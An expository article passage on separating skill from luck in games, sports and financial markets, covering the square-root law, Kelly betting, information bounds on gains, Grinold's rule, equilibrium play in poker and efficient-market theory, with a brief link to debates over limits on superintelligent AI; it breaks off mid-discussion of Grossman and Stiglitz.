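# Skill and luck in poker, sports and financial markets, and how far noise limits the payoff to greater intelligence

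## What skill, luck and noise mean, and why the question matters

In poker, team sports and share trading, the better competitor often loses. A strong poker player can play a hand correctly and lose on the last card, and a football team can take most of the shots in a match and still lose. Ability does show over a season or a career, but how soon it shows and how much advantage it gives differ greatly between fields. Research on the subject draws on probability theory, game theory, sports statistics and finance. It now also matters in arguments about artificial intelligence, where the question is how much a far more intelligent competitor can win if chance decides much of the result.

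### Skill, luck and edge

Skill is the part of a competitor's results that comes from their own decisions and ability. It tends to persist, so a chess player who beats the rest of a club this year will probably beat them next year. Luck is the part that the competitor did not control and that does not persist, such as a lottery win. The investment strategist Michael Mauboussin, who popularised the distinction in *The Success Equation* (2012), gave three conditions for luck in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton. Luck happens to a person or an organisation, it can be good or bad, and one could reasonably have expected a different outcome. He rejects the saying that people make their own luck, because hard work and persistence are within a person's control and so count as skill.

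Mauboussin looks for persistence in data to tell skill from luck. In baseball, a team's on-base percentage (how often its batters reach base) correlates more strongly from one season to the next than its batting average does, which he takes as a sign that it reflects more skill. His book also offers a quicker test, repeated in strategy+business's review, which is to ask whether you could lose on purpose. A chess player can do so in a few moves, but a gambler who has to bet on red or black cannot.

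Control is hard to define, however. Rock paper scissors has no dice, and both players choose their moves freely, yet a novice often beats an experienced player. In *Ludometrics*, Gilbert and Wells (2018) therefore count as luck any part of the results that doesn't reflect a player's steady ability, whether it comes from dice, guessing an opponent's choice or an off day. They borrow an extreme case from an earlier book on game design, in which one player picks an eight-digit number and the other has ten seconds to name the digit of pi in that position. The answer is a fixed mathematical fact, but a person can only guess it.

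*Probabilities and Payoffs* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2025) describes a fair coin that pays $2 for heads and $1 for tails. Its expected value, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is $1.50. If someone sells tosses of this coin for $1.45, the buyer has an edge, meaning an average gain per bet, of 5 cents. The bet is a zero-sum game because the seller loses exactly what the buyer gains. Mauboussin and Callahan use "edge" in much the same way for investors, as the gap between what a security costs and what it is worth.

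The standard deviation measures how far single results typically fall from their average. Here it is 50 cents, ten times the edge, because every toss pays either $1 or $2 and the average is $1.50. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured average and the true one, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials. After 100 tosses it is 5 cents, as large as the edge, so a buyer who kept careful accounts could not yet be confident of having an edge. After 10,000 tosses it is half a cent, small enough to make the edge clear.

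### From roulette to chess

Mauboussin arranges activities along a line from pure luck to pure skill. The *Financial Analysts Journal* (2017), in a review of *The Success Equation*, names roulette as an example of one end and marathon running as an example of the other, with ice hockey nearer to luck and basketball nearer to skill. Among games, chess usually stands for pure skill. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, place poker and backgammon between roulette and chess, and they give the line a mathematical form. Think of a game as a mixture. With probability α a coin toss picks the winner, and the rest of the time the players meet in a contest of skill, in which the stronger player's chance rises with the difference in ability, s. The probability of winning is then

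P = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−s)).

Roulette has α = 1 and chess has α = 0. As s grows without limit, P approaches 1 − α/2, so in a game with α = 0.4, an infinitely good player would still lose one time in five. Measurement is needed to tell whether any real sport gives the weaker side such a minimum chance of winning. Upsets alone do not prove it, because evenly matched players produce upsets too.

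Another way to measure the skill in a game is to compare it with chess in which coin flips replace half of the real results. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler made this comparison, and *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021) reports that it ranks the German card game Skat level with backgammon and above poker, but below the half-random chess. They had only a small set of Skat games.

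Gilbert and Wells think a single line from luck to skill is too simple, since a game can have much or little of each. Tic-tac-toe has little of either, and slot machines have luck but hardly any skill. Chess takes a lot of skill and involves little luck. Poker has plenty of both. Players study it for years without reaching the limit of good play, yet the result of any one hand is nearly arbitrary. Heavy luck in single results therefore does not mean that existing players have learned all there is to learn, and a superior competitor may still have room to improve on them.

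Where an activity falls on the line between luck and skill depends on who is competing and how long the contest lasts. Gilbert and Wells give rough figures for chess, in which a player rated 1300 might win 20% of games against randomly chosen opponents and a player rated 2000 might win 95%. But when two players rated 2000 play each other, neither is the favourite. Jerdee and Newman make the same point about elite tournaments, where everyone is an international master or better and few distinguishable levels of play remain. Length matters because it adds trials. Mauboussin remarks that a five-set tennis match contains so many points that by the end we more or less know who was the more skilful.

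He also describes what he calls the paradox of skill, in which luck can decide more of the result as competitors improve. The idea goes back to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who wondered why no major-league baseball player had batted over .400 since Ted Williams in 1941. Gould concluded that better recruiting and training had made players better and more alike in ability, so skill accounted for less of the difference between their records. But the paradox applies when the whole field improves together. A newcomer far better than the rest would widen the spread of ability again, so luck's large role among near-equals is weak evidence about how that newcomer would do.

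### Noise that nobody can remove, and noise that somebody can

Irreducible noise is variation in outcomes that no competitor, however able, could predict or control. Much of what people call chance does not meet that standard. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, contrast a die with a radioactive atom. The die obeys mechanical laws, so anyone with enough microscopic information about the throw could work out the result. The roll is random only relative to a model that leaves those details out. In standard quantum mechanics, physical law makes radioactive decay random, and no richer model removes the uncertainty.

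Computing power can matter as much as information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret key into a long stream of digits. Someone with the key can reproduce every digit, but an observer without it can't tell a strong generator's output from true randomness with any feasible amount of computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on the observation that the same data can look random or structured depending on the observer's computing resources.

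Even in roulette, the standard example of pure luck, how predictable the outcome is depends on what the observer can measure. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, which gives an expected return of 36/37 − 1, or −2.7%. But casinos have traditionally accepted bets for some time after the ball and wheel start to move, which lets gamblers measure the motion before they bet. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, timed the rotations of ball and wheel on a casino-grade table, used a simple model to predict when the ball would drop, and reported an expected return of at least 18%. In 2004 the police arrested three gamblers who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones, but let them keep the money because they had broken no law. These methods all require observing the moving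 ball, so if a casino with well-balanced wheels stopped taking bets before the spin, the gamblers would lose their advantage, however good their model.

In a card game, the rules hide some information from every player from the start. A shuffled deck has a definite order, and a player who knew it would win a lot of money. *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* also describes the work of Borm and van der Genugten, who use such an imaginary player as a benchmark when they separate skill from chance. But a proper shuffle leaves every fair player equally ignorant of the next card. A clever player can infer something about the opponents' cards from the way they bet, but no amount of intelligence helps in inferring the order of the undealt cards.

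Share prices are a mixed case, because a movement over the next few seconds may be random to one trader and partly predictable to another with better equipment. In *How and When are High-Frequency Stock Returns Predictable?*, Aït-Sahalia, Fan and colleagues (2022) trained machine-learning models on records of trades and quotes for 101 large American stocks in 2019 and 2020. For the median stock, the models predicted the direction of the next trade with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This advantage disappeared within five minutes. About 80% of it came from data on the most recent 10 milliseconds, 10 transactions or 10 lots, and it fell sharply when the researchers slightly delayed the data. They note that predictability is rare and inconsistent over the longer horizons of ordinary investors. Even a correct forecast is profitable only if the gain exceeds the costs of trading.

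### What chance might limit

The question comes up in debates about superhuman AI because some writers think unpredictability limits what any intelligence could achieve. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that tiny uncertainties, which physics guarantees, can grow until no mind could predict large-scale motion. In its pinball example, each collision with a disk multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by about five, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of the disks after 12 bounces. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that such limits exist but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. A reader's comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* adds that two claims have been conflated, since an AI could fall well short of knowing everything and still have ample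 room to surpass humans.

Games and markets allow a more exact version of this dispute because their results are scored. The claim that "chance limits the better player" may refer to the probability of winning one contest, the average gain per contest, or the total gain over many contests. In a casino, these differ greatly. When a customer bets on red at a European roulette table, the house wins 19 times in 37, barely more than half, and its average gain is 2.7 cents per dollar staked. Its total gain over a year of such bets can still be very large, and close to certain.

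Noise affects the chance of winning once and the average gain differently. When luck alone decides some share of contests, as in Jerdee and Newman's formula, it puts a fixed limit on the chance of winning any one of them. The average gain depends on the size of the wins as well as their number. Mauboussin and Callahan give the example of a hypothetical drug with an expected value of $550,000, even though it brings in $137,500 or less 70% of the time. Noise that only scatters results around the average does not change the average. Noise that hides useful information from everyone does lower the most that anyone can gain, because nobody can act on that information.

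The total gain depends on how often the competitor can repeat the bet and how much money they can stake each time. Over many bets, even a small edge can produce a large gain, but other people may then stop it from growing. Small and Tse retell the story of Jagger, an English mechanic who is said to have gone to Monte Carlo in 1873, where his assistants logged the results of six roulette wheels for five weeks. He found a bias in each wheel and won steadily, even after the casino moved the wheels between tables, because he learned to recognise them. His method failed only when the casino began to rearrange the partitions between the pockets.

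The usual measure of average gain in poker is bb/100, the number of big blinds a player wins per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that players post before the cards are dealt. In a game with a $2 big blind, a player who wins 5 bb/100 makes $10 per 100 hands on average. Some research papers instead use thousandths of a big blind per hand, and 1 bb/100 equals 10 of these units.

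## What mathematics says about small edges and repetition

Repetition can turn a small edge into a nearly certain profit. Suppose a bettor repeatedly makes even-odds bets, gaining or losing the amount staked each time, and wins 52% of them. The edge is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, or 4 cents per dollar staked on average. The bettor might be a card player with a small advantage, or a trader who predicts the direction of a price correctly slightly more often than not. Assume for now that the bets are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of winning another.

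### The square-root law

With stakes of $1, the average profit after n bets is 0.04n dollars. The scatter around that average grows more slowly. For independent bets the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so n bets have n times the variance of one bet but only √n times its standard deviation. One bet has a standard deviation of almost exactly $1, because it brings either +$1 or −$1 and the average is close to zero. The average profit, measured in standard deviations of the total, is therefore

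z = 0.04n / √n = 0.04√n.

When n is large, the total roughly follows a bell curve, and z is the number of standard deviations between break-even and the average. After 100 bets, the average profit is $4 and the standard deviation is $10, so z is 0.4 and about 66% of the curve lies above break-even. (This counts a tie, which happens about 7% of the time, as half a success.) After 10,000 bets, the average profit is $400 and the standard deviation is $100, so z is 4 and the chance of being ahead is over 99.99%, even though the bettor's edge on each bet has not changed.

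Because the spread of results from luck grows with the square root of the number of bets, a bettor with half the edge needs four times as many bets to have the same chance of being ahead. For a bettor with a 52% chance of winning each bet, that chance reaches 98% after about 2,500 bets. At 51%, it takes 10,000. Skill also takes this long to show in a record. After 2,500 bets, the standard error of the win rate is one percentage point, so a 52% record is only two standard errors above the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

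### Going broke on the way

A large expected profit after 10,000 bets is no help to someone who runs out of money after 200. Probability theorists call this problem gambler's ruin, and for even-money bets it has a short solution. Write p for the chance of winning a bet and q for the chance of losing it, and let r be the chance that a bettor who stakes $1 at a time ever falls $1 below the starting point. The bettor can lose the first bet, with probability q. Or the bettor can win it, with probability p, and later fall by $2, which takes two separate declines of $1, each with probability r. So r = q + pr². The equation has two solutions, 1 and q/p, and the second applies when the bettor has an edge. Losing a bankroll of N dollars takes N such declines, which gives

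chance of ruin = (q/p)^N.

A bettor who wins 52% of bets has about a 13.5% chance of eventually going broke when starting with $25, and about a 0.03% chance when starting with $100. Doubling the bankroll squares the chance of ruin. Greater skill also lowers the risk. At 55%, the bettor with $25 has only a 0.7% chance of ruin. Without an edge, a bettor who plays forever against an opponent with unlimited funds is certain to go broke, however large the bankroll.

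### How much to stake

A bettor who always stakes $1 misses the chance to bet more after winning. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the best fraction of the bettor's money to stake. He imagined a gambler whose private wire carries the results of baseball games between equally matched teams while bets at even odds are still open. If the wire never makes an error, the gambler should bet everything and will double the money each time.

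If the wire sometimes makes errors, betting everything still gives the highest average wealth, but the average becomes a poor guide. At 52%, average wealth after ten such bets is 1.48 times the starting sum. Only about one gambler in 700 has any money left, however, and that one has 1,024 times the starting sum. Kelly therefore looked for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of current wealth, each win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many bets, the average growth per bet, in natural logarithms, is

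G = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

Growth is greatest where the derivative, p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), equals zero, which happens at f = p − q. With a 52% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 4% of current wealth, and G is 0.0008. Because this growth compounds, wealth typically grows about 2.2-fold in 1,000 bets and about 3,000-fold in 10,000. Someone who starts with $25 and always stakes $1 makes the same first bet as a Kelly bettor with $25. After 10,000 bets, the $1 bettor has about $425 on average, if the money lasts, while the Kelly bettor typically has about $75,000.

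For small edges, G is close to half the square of the edge, so a modest gain in forecasting ability has a large effect on growth. Raising the chance of winning each bet from 52% to 55% makes wealth grow about six times as fast.

| Chance of winning one bet | Chance of being ahead after 100 equal stakes | Kelly stake | Growth per bet (natural log) | Bets needed to double wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
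| 52% | 66% | 4% | 0.0008 | 866 |
| 55% | 84% | 10% | 0.0050 | 138 |
| 60% | 98% | 20% | 0.0201 | 34 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.6931 | 1 |

The growth figures describe the typical bettor, but individual results vary widely. With a 52% chance of winning, each bet moves wealth up or down by about 4%, roughly 50 times the average growth per bet. About 27% of Kelly bettors are still behind after 1,000 bets, and about 2% after 10,000. If they staked the same amount on every bet, only about 10% would be behind after 1,000 bets, but they would also have less to gain.

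Betting too much is worse than betting too little. At half the Kelly stake, the bettor keeps three quarters of the maximum growth rate, but at twice the Kelly stake the growth rate falls to zero. At three times the Kelly stake, which is 12% of wealth, a typical fortune shrinks by about 90% over 1,000 bets, even though every bet is favourable. Overrating one's own skill is therefore expensive. A bettor who wins 52% of the time but believes the figure is 54% will stake 8% of wealth and gain nothing in the long run.

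Kelly proved that, with probability one, his gambler will eventually get and stay ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction. Breiman showed in 1961 that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is the best long-run policy for independent bets. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) extended the result to markets in which returns can depend on the past in any way.

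These results hold only if the bettor can reinvest winnings and vary the stake. Kelly describes a gambler whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should pick the bet with the highest average gain, and at 52% he would make about $2 a year. A trading strategy that can absorb only a limited amount of money is much like this, because its profits stop compounding once it reaches that limit. Every edge must have some such limit. At 55%, a bettor following the formula would multiply his wealth by more than 10²¹ over 10,000 bets, and nobody could pay out such winnings.

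### The most that information can be worth

Kelly was mainly interested in communication, and his paper connects the gambler's growth rate to Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in any question with two equally likely answers. The mutual information between what a bettor knows and the outcome of a bet is the average amount by which that knowledge reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is also the average number of bits that the knowledge saves someone recording the outcome as briefly as possible.

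A perfect wire supplies one bit per game, since it removes all the uncertainty. A wire that is right 52% of the time leaves 0.99885 bits of uncertainty, so it supplies only 0.00115. Kelly showed that at fair odds the gambler's best growth rate, in doublings of wealth per bet, equals the number of bits the wire supplies per game. For the 52% wire, that is 0.00115 doublings per bet, or one every 866 bets.

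Barron and Cover (1988) extended the idea to a stock market in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*. Their investor divides money among any number of shares and can change the division every period. Learning something about the coming returns raises the best attainable growth rate by an amount between zero and the mutual information, so each bit can at most double the investor's final wealth. The bound holds even though, as Erkip and Cover (1998) note in *The Efficiency of Investment Information*, there is no general formula for the best portfolio outside the special case of a horse race.

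The proof begins with an investor who has the wrong probabilities. Barron and Cover show that the growth lost through this error is at most the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the believed ones. Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits per outcome needed to record the outcomes with a code designed for the wrong probabilities. Someone who mistakes the 52% bet for a fair one, and so doesn't bet, loses exactly the 0.0008 of growth per bet that the Kelly bettor earns. An investor who lacks a signal is in a similar position, because knowing the signal would change the correct probabilities. For each signal, the loss is at most the relative entropy between the correct probabilities with the signal and those without it. Averaged over all possible signals, this relative entropy equals the mutual information, so the average loss cannot exceed the mutual information.

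Information can also be worth much less than the bound. In one of Barron and Cover's examples, the first of two shares always keeps its value, and the second falls to either a half or three quarters of its price, with equal probability. Knowing in advance which fall will happen gives the investor one bit of information. But the investor cannot sell short in this model and would never hold a share that is certain to fall, so the information brings no gain.

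The theorem gives an exact meaning to the claim that noise caps the payoff to intelligence. Suppose the best possible forecast from everything observable before an even-money bet is right 55% of the time. Then nobody's wealth can grow faster than 0.0050 per bet in the long run, because reasoning cannot extract information about the outcome that the observations do not contain. The cap applies to growth per bet, so total growth has no limit if the bets continue. A competitor who reaches this 55% limit while rivals with the same data reach only 52% can grow their wealth six times as fast. New measurements can also raise the cap, as gamblers found when they timed the roulette ball.

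The bound applies only to the growth that information adds. Kelly found that a gambler can also profit without a wire when the posted odds differ from the true probabilities, provided the bookmaker takes no commission. Commission can remove a real edge. If a winning $11 bet earns a profit of $10, as is common in American sports betting, the break-even win rate is 52.4%, and the bettor who wins 52% of the time does best to stake nothing.

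### Grinold's rule

Investment managers know the square-root law in a form that Richard Grinold, who later ran research at Barclays Global Investors, published in 1989 as the "fundamental law of active management":

information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth.

The information ratio is a fund's average return above its benchmark, such as a share index, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The information coefficient measures forecasting skill as the correlation between forecasts and results. Breadth is the number of independent bets in the period, usually a year. The rule is that the information ratio equals the information coefficient times the square root of breadth. *Dispersion and Alpha Conversion* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) illustrates it with a casino's edge on red in roulette. The ratio rises from 0.027 on one bet to 27 on a million bets, because the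 square root of a million is 1,000.

For the 52% bettor, the correlation between forecast and result is 0.04, so Grinold's rule gives an information ratio of 0.04√n, the same quantity as z above. *Quant 4.0* (2023) describes the rule as an application of the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent bets approximately follows a bell curve. Mauboussin and Callahan consider a long-term information ratio of 0.50 or better excellent. Reaching it would take about 156 independent even-money bets a year at 52% accuracy, but only six or seven at 60%. The rule also explains how trading firms can profit from huge numbers of trades that succeed only slightly more than half the time.

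The win rate alone measures skill only when wins and losses are the same size. Mauboussin and Callahan use a formula by the bond manager Ronald Van Loon to compare other combinations of win rate and payoff size. With 50 bets, an investor can reach an information ratio of 0.3 by winning 80% of the time with gains 0.3 times as large as the losses, or by winning 30% of the time with gains 2.6 times as large as the losses.

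Skill may fall as breadth rises, so the rule is not a reason to make as many bets as possible. *Quant 4.0* gives the example of a trading program that accepts weaker signals, and therefore more false ones, in order to trade more often. If the 52% bettor goes from 100 bets to 400 and the win rate slips to 51%, the ratio stays at 0.4 despite the extra work. *How many independent bets are there in an emerging market?* (Polakow and Gebbie, 2018) argues that such a decline is normal, since someone who understands South African industrial companies has no particular reason to understand Chinese private equity.

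### Bets that win and lose together

The square-root law also depends on independence. Two bets are correlated if they tend to win together and lose together, and even a slight correlation matters when there are many of them. For N bets of equal size with an average correlation ρ between pairs, the variance of the total is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The N bets are then worth only

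N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As N grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of bets, 100 bets are worth about 50 independent ones, 1,000 are worth 91, and 10,000 are worth 99. The 52% bettor who makes 10,000 bets of this kind has roughly a 66% chance of being ahead, as after 100 independent bets. The average profit is still $400, but the risk no longer shrinks in comparison.

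Bailey, López de Prado and del Pozo (2012), in *The Strategy Approval Decision*, apply the same formula to a firm that runs several trading strategies. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. Sixteen strategies with Sharpe ratios of 0.75 and pairwise correlations of 0.2 have a combined ratio of 1.5. Adding more such strategies could never raise it above 1.68. The calculation gives every strategy an equal share of the risk, and a firm that weights them more skilfully may do better. Bailey and colleagues also show that a firm can improve its ratio by adding a strategy that loses money on average, if that strategy tends to win when the others lose.

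In share markets the correlation usually comes from causes affecting many companies at once. Kraut, Michaud and Michaud (2005), in *Information Ratio of Factor Based Alpha*, show that when a fund's excess return depends on such shared factors, its information ratio has an upper bound however many shares it holds. Polakow and Gebbie estimated the number of independent bets in an actual market by using correlations to count the separate directions of movement in daily returns. For 41 of the most liquid shares in Johannesburg over 4.3 years, they found no more than eight. Gold-mining shares moved together, as did banks. Adding eight series of government bonds raised the count to nine, and adding 13 international assets raised it to 13. For a forecaster who is right 60% of the time, Grinold's rule gives a ratio of about 1.3 with 41 independent bets but less than 0.6 with eight. Their counting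 method is a rough convention, and another would give a somewhat different number, but the gap between 41 and eight is large.

Bets can share a risk even if the underlying assets do not move together, because they all depend on the forecaster's skill, which may vary. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* (Qian and Hua, 2004) examined 60 quantitative strategies on American shares with quarterly data from 1987 to 2003. Qian and Hua used a standard commercial model to set each portfolio's expected risk at 5% a year, but the actual risk averaged 7.7% and reached 13.1% for one strategy. They attribute the difference to changes in the information coefficient over time, since a method that forecasts well in one quarter may fail in the next. In their simplest formula, the information ratio is the average information coefficient divided by its standard deviation, so it does not depend on breadth.

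For example, suppose the 52% bettor's true win rate is 54.5% in good years and 49.5% in bad ones, the two are equally likely, and nobody can predict which is coming. The information coefficient then averages 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the ratio for one year cannot exceed 0.8, however many bets the bettor makes. Any two bets in the same year have a correlation of 0.0025, because both depend on whether the year is good or bad, so a year's bets are worth at most 400 independent ones. More years still help, because each is good or bad independently of the others.

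A trader cannot detect this problem just by checking whether two forecasting methods look different. Nunes (2026) proves in *Signal Correlation, IC, and PnL Dependence* that, without further assumptions, the correlation between two methods' forecasts across shares does not limit the correlation between their profits over time, or vice versa. Two methods may choose quite different shares and still do well in the same months, and two that choose similar shares may have nearly unrelated profits.

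The limit set by correlation depends partly on skill, because a skilled competitor can find bets that share fewer risks. Cutting the average correlation from 0.01 to 0.0025 raises the limit from the equivalent of 100 independent bets to 400 and doubles the best attainable ratio. But part of the correlation may come from events that nobody can foresee or hedge against, and making more bets does not reduce that part of the risk.

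### Contests that happen only once

In a contest held only once, a competitor with a 52% chance of winning has a 48% chance of losing, with no further rounds to make up for a loss. Some single contests contain repetition, as a long tennis match does, but this helps the stronger competitor only a little when the edge is small and the repetitions are few. A team with a 52% chance of winning each game wins a best-of-seven series only about 54% of the time.

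The mathematics of growth also offers only a little help here. Cover (2008), in *The Natural Mathematics Arising in Information Theory and Investment*, lists "competitive one-shot optimality" among the properties of growth-optimal investing, so its advantages are not confined to the long run. Barron and Cover's proofs use the related fact that the ratio of a rival's final wealth to the growth-optimal investor's averages at most 1, even after a single period. A rival therefore has at most a one-in-ten chance of ending up ten times as rich as that investor.

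Yet a rival can be more likely than not to finish ahead of the Kelly bettor. If each makes one bet with a 52% chance of winning, a rival who stakes everything has a 52% chance of doubling his money and a 48% chance of going broke, while the Kelly bettor ends with at most 1.04 times the starting sum. Kelly accepted that for a game with a fixed end, the right stake depends on how much the gambler values a fortune compared with how much he minds being broke.

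## What a perfect player could win from strong opponents or from an efficient market

Both chance and the skill of the opponents limit how much a better competitor can win. In a zero-sum game, even a perfect player can profit only from the other players' mistakes. Two perfect players of tic-tac-toe always draw, although the game involves no luck.

### Equilibrium play

Suppose the loser of each round of rock paper scissors pays the winner $1. A player who picks each move at random with probability one third wins as often as they lose, whatever the opponent does. If both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. More generally, *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) states that a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game cannot lose on average, as long as the rules favour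 neither side or the players take turns in the better position.

In rock paper scissors this strategy can't win on average either. In most games it can, because opponents can make moves that are simply bad. If rock paper scissors had a fourth move, twig, which lost to the other three and drew with itself, the equilibrium strategy would never use it. An opponent who picked twig one time in ten would lose an average of 10 cents a round to the equilibrium player, even if the equilibrium player didn't notice.

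Poker has many moves like twig. One example, from *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018), is playing a 2 and a 7 of different suits, which players consider the worst starting hand in the two-player game. A player should fold it at once, because every other action loses more on average.

The same paper defines the exploitability of a strategy as how much more it loses, on average, to a worst-case opponent than perfect play would. The worst-case opponent knows the strategy but not the hidden cards. In rock paper scissors played for $1 a round, always choosing rock has an exploitability of $1 a round, since paper beats it every time, and the equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. In a fair two-player game, no opponent, however intelligent, can win more from a strategy on average than its exploitability. A vastly better player may therefore win a lot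 from a weak opponent but almost nothing from one who plays close to equilibrium.

### Exploiting an opponent

Equilibrium play often wins less than this ceiling. If an opponent picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the equilibrium player only breaks even. A player who always picks paper wins 25 cents a round on average, but would lose $1 a round if the opponent switched to scissors. Mixing the two strategies reduces the gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. Someone who plays paper in a fifth of the rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest wins 5 cents a round on average and risks losing 20. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how quickly the opponent would notice and respond.

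A player can start with the equilibrium strategy and move away from it as the opponent's weaknesses become clear. Brown and Sandholm point out that, except in certain restricted forms, this makes the player exploitable, because the opponent can also change strategy at any moment. They add that, outside small games, existing methods needed too many observations to compete with human ability.

The square-root law helps explain why. If an opponent picks rock 40% of the time, it takes about 200 rounds for that frequency to be two standard errors above one third, and exploiting the bias wins an average of only 10 cents a round if the other two moves are equally common. A poker player has to estimate many such frequencies, some of them for situations that rarely arise. The programs that first surpassed humans at checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all tried to approximate an equilibrium instead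 of looking for their opponents' weaknesses. A far more intelligent player might recognise a habit from fewer hands, by understanding why the opponent has it, but could still win no more from it than the best response to that habit would earn.

### Two kinds of mistake

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) separates expected-value mistakes from frequency mistakes. An expected-value mistake is a move that a perfect player would never make and that loses money against perfect play, such as twig in a game of rock, paper, scissors and twig. A frequency mistake means making a move from the equilibrium strategy too often or too rarely, such as playing rock half the time. It costs nothing until an opponent adapts.

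Bluffing in poker shows the difference. Suppose the pot is $100 and one player bets $100 on the last round, holding either a hand that is sure to win or a worthless one. The opponent, whose hand beats only a bluff, must pay $100 for the chance to win $200. If one bet in three is a bluff, calling and folding are equally good. If half the bets are bluffs, an opponent who always calls gains $50 per bet on average. If none are, the opponent can safely fold every time.

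An opponent who follows the equilibrium strategy calls half the time here. A bluff wins $100 half the time and loses $100 half the time, so on average it earns the same as giving up. Against this opponent, the bettor's average result is the same whether they bluff with every worthless hand or with none. A fixed equilibrium player therefore wins less than it could when opponents bluff badly, though it can't be tricked into calling too often.

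Provost and colleagues raise the distinction because their own poker program, the opponent in their tests, does not adjust to individual players. Tests against it therefore measure only expected-value mistakes. Before the shared cards were dealt, one AI language model they tested reraised only with the very best hands, so a clever opponent could have guessed its hand and adjusted. A model's score against a fixed opponent can thus understate how much an adapting player would win from it.

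### Three or more players

With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that you won't lose. In a two-player game, you gain whatever your opponent loses by playing badly, but with three players, one opponent's odd choice may benefit the other opponent at your expense.

A simple coin game shows this. Three players each choose heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays $1 to each of them. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and break even on average. But if two of them always choose heads, the third, still choosing at random, differs from them half the time and loses $1 a round on average. The two may have arranged this, or they may just both like heads. The third player could avoid the loss by choosing heads too, but only after noticing the pattern.

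Another difficulty is that players who each compute an equilibrium separately may not end up in one together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. The players are evenly spaced in every equilibrium, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. If each player works out one of these equilibria alone and picks a point from it, the chosen points probably won't be evenly spaced. This problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

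A strong player can still win at a table of six without such a guarantee, as Brown and Sandholm's program did against elite professionals. But how much a player can win depends on how the opponents play against one another as well as against that player. The same is true in a financial market, which may have millions of participants.

### Efficient markets

Traders who compete to find mistakes in prices also remove them. If everyone knew that a share now selling at $100 would sell at $110 tomorrow, buyers would bid it up to about $110 today. Samuelson, in *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965), turned this idea into a theorem. Consider a contract to deliver wheat at a later date T, and suppose that its price today, P₀, is the best forecast of the wheat price S on that date, given everything known today. Tomorrow's price, P₁, will be the best forecast given everything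 known tomorrow. Writing E₀ and E₁ for averages based on today's and tomorrow's knowledge,

E₀[P₁] = E₀[E₁[S]] = E₀[S] = P₀.

The middle step holds because nobody can expect to revise a good forecast in a particular direction. The expected change in price is therefore zero. Price changes look random in such a market because traders have already used what they know, and only news can move the price. An outsider could easily mistake this unpredictability for a lack of skill among the traders.

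In *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1970) called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" all available information. The hypothesis predicts that nobody can use this information to earn more from shares than the normal return for waiting and bearing risk. Fama sorted tests of the hypothesis by the information they consider. Weak-form tests check whether past prices help predict returns, semi-strong tests check whether prices adjust properly to public announcements such as company earnings, and strong-form tests check whether some investors profit from information that others lack. He thought the hypothesis had held up well, with a few exceptions in the strong-form tests, but called it an extreme hypothesis that nobody should expect to be literally true.

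Testing market efficiency also requires a hypothesis about what return is normal. If small companies' shares return two percentage points a year more than large companies' shares, the market may be underpricing the small companies, or investors may be demanding a higher return for taking a risk. In a 1991 sequel to his review, Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem and concluded that market efficiency cannot be tested on its own.

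He gave the example of prices that drift far from a company's real value and take several years to come back. Tests on daily or weekly returns would barely detect this pattern, because such prices look random over short periods. Tests over several years might detect the reversals, but reversals could also appear in an efficient market if the return that investors demand rises and falls with business conditions. Claims about skill are ambiguous in the same way, because measuring an investor's excess return requires an estimate of the normal return.

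### Why prices must leave something to find

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already contained all available information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it. In their model, traders divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one. They can pay to learn part of the risky asset's payoff, but nobody can predict the rest. Informed traders buy when their information is favorable, which pushes up the price, so others can learn something from the price without paying.

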